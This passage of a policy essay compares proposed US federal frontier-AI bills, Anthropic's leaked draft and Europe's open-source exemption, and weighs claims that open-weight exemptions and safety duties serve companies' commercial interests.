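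The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, which FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how a block would have worked in the July version:

1. An independent evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
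2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. It lasts up to 45 days, and the developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem.
3. A final order requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding.
4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

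An order could also cover training or internal use, so the Secretary could act on a model the public did not know about. The July version would have made these orders the only way for a federal agency to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. Each order would also have had to state its basis.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, lists the release of weights among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company could sell a model through an API for a year and then have to reassess it before publishing the weights. In Europe, by contrast, publishing under a suitable licence can reduce a developer's duties. Both approaches can make sense, because the European exemption is from documentation duties, while the American bill addresses danger. Europe also withdraws its exemption when the danger is high enough.

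Trahan's revised version still sets no binding federal safety standards. The July bill would have overridden state laws on catastrophic risk, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but none of the three bills in December would override stronger state laws.

Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval for every release of an advanced model, and would use independent organisations to check the models. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators work inside the companies and test models before both internal use and public release. It would also allow limits on how quickly a developer's models improve. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. At the pace of 2026, several generations of models could appear in that time.

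### Anthropic's leaked draft

Politico published Anthropic's draft on 16 October. The draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before it could block a model. The judge would have to weigh the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of allowing the release.

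The draft would also let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and the states would lose most of their power to do so.

After the June export order, Anthropic had a fair reason to want a judge involved, since a court could have asked for evidence. Court cases take time, though. A judge who rules after three weeks can still order a company to switch off a hosted model, but the ruling comes too late if the company has already published the weights.

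The draft also fits badly with Dario Amodei's proposal in July that governments require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model. It requires outside assessments, but these are a weak test because any self-certified firm can provide them and no regulator can set standards for them. Hashim prefers some of the draft to the FRONTIER Act, including its rules on company security and on models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

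### Access as an escape from duties

Critics of open-weight developers can cite several events in the history of these laws. Mistral opposed rules on all general-purpose models while it was known for open ones, and then launched a closed one. Opponents of SB 1047 used arguments about open release to attack the whole bill, including the parts that applied to closed models. Within two weeks of the July 2026 letter on open weights, officials exempted open models from the new federal testing scheme.

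Europe's exemption also attaches a legal benefit to the term "open source". Meta applied the term for years to licences that fail the Commission's test. If regulators had accepted that usage, Meta could have claimed lighter duties for any Llama model below the systemic-risk threshold.

But the savings are too small to explain why a company would publish a valuable model. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million hours of chip time, which would cost $62 million at $2 an hour. Even if the documents that Europe waives cost $1 million to prepare, the exemption would save less than 2% of the training cost, and this model was too large to qualify. A company could easily lose more in sales by giving a model away than it would save on documents.

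The wish to escape legal duties therefore explains companies' lobbying better than their decisions to release models. A company that already publishes models for other reasons will naturally argue that new rules should exempt them. Companies have fought hardest against compulsory tests and liability, which would cost such a company far more than documentation. Mistral did not oppose every duty, since it later signed Europe's code of practice. The volunteers and research groups who asked for lighter treatment in 2023 had little to sell and no legal department to do the paperwork.

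### Duties as protection for large firms

Supporters of open models, conversely, accuse the largest companies of wanting regulation because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license powerful AI models. Schiff (September 2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation".

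Fixed costs do take a larger share of revenue at small companies. Suppose testing, documentation and lawyers cost €3 million a year. That would be 6% of revenue for a start-up that earns €50 million and 0.015% for a company that earns €20 billion. Europe's maximum fine is also proportionally larger for small companies, because it is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €30 million could in theory be fined half its turnover, though the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

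American lawmakers have mostly written their rules to avoid this. SB 53 applies its main duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million. The July version of the FRONTIER Act required companies to hire an evaluator for continuous assessment only if they had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said the bill focused on a "handful" of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Because these duties fall only on the largest firms, they do little to protect those firms from smaller competitors.

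The largest firms have not consistently asked for strict rules either. OpenAI lobbied to soften the EU Act while calling for regulation in general. Anthropic's draft would have made it harder to block Anthropic's own models, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the company feared rules against itself more than it cared about enforcing rules on everyone. A federal law that replaces strict state laws would suit a large company very well because it would reduce the company's duties, not because it would keep others out.

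Binding duties also have supporters who sell no AI. On 16 September 2026, Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and many other groups asked the Senate for independent audits and mandatory government standards (ARI (2026)). They also asked Congress to let the states go further. They argued that companies could not be trusted to write their own safety rules, so their support is hard to describe as an attempt to protect OpenAI.

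The accusation is stronger when a duty requires controls that are possible only when the developer hosts the model, such as monitoring users or shutting the model down. A developer that releases open weights could not comply, however large or careful it was, so a revenue threshold would not help it. The shutdown rule in the first versions of SB 1047 had this problem, and a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's would too if the regulator based approval on such controls.

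A regulator could instead limit how dangerous a model can be as released and let each developer choose how to meet that limit. Open developers could then publish any model that was below the limit even without safeguards, and closed companies would keep their advantage only for models above it. How much this protects closed companies depends on where the government sets the limit.
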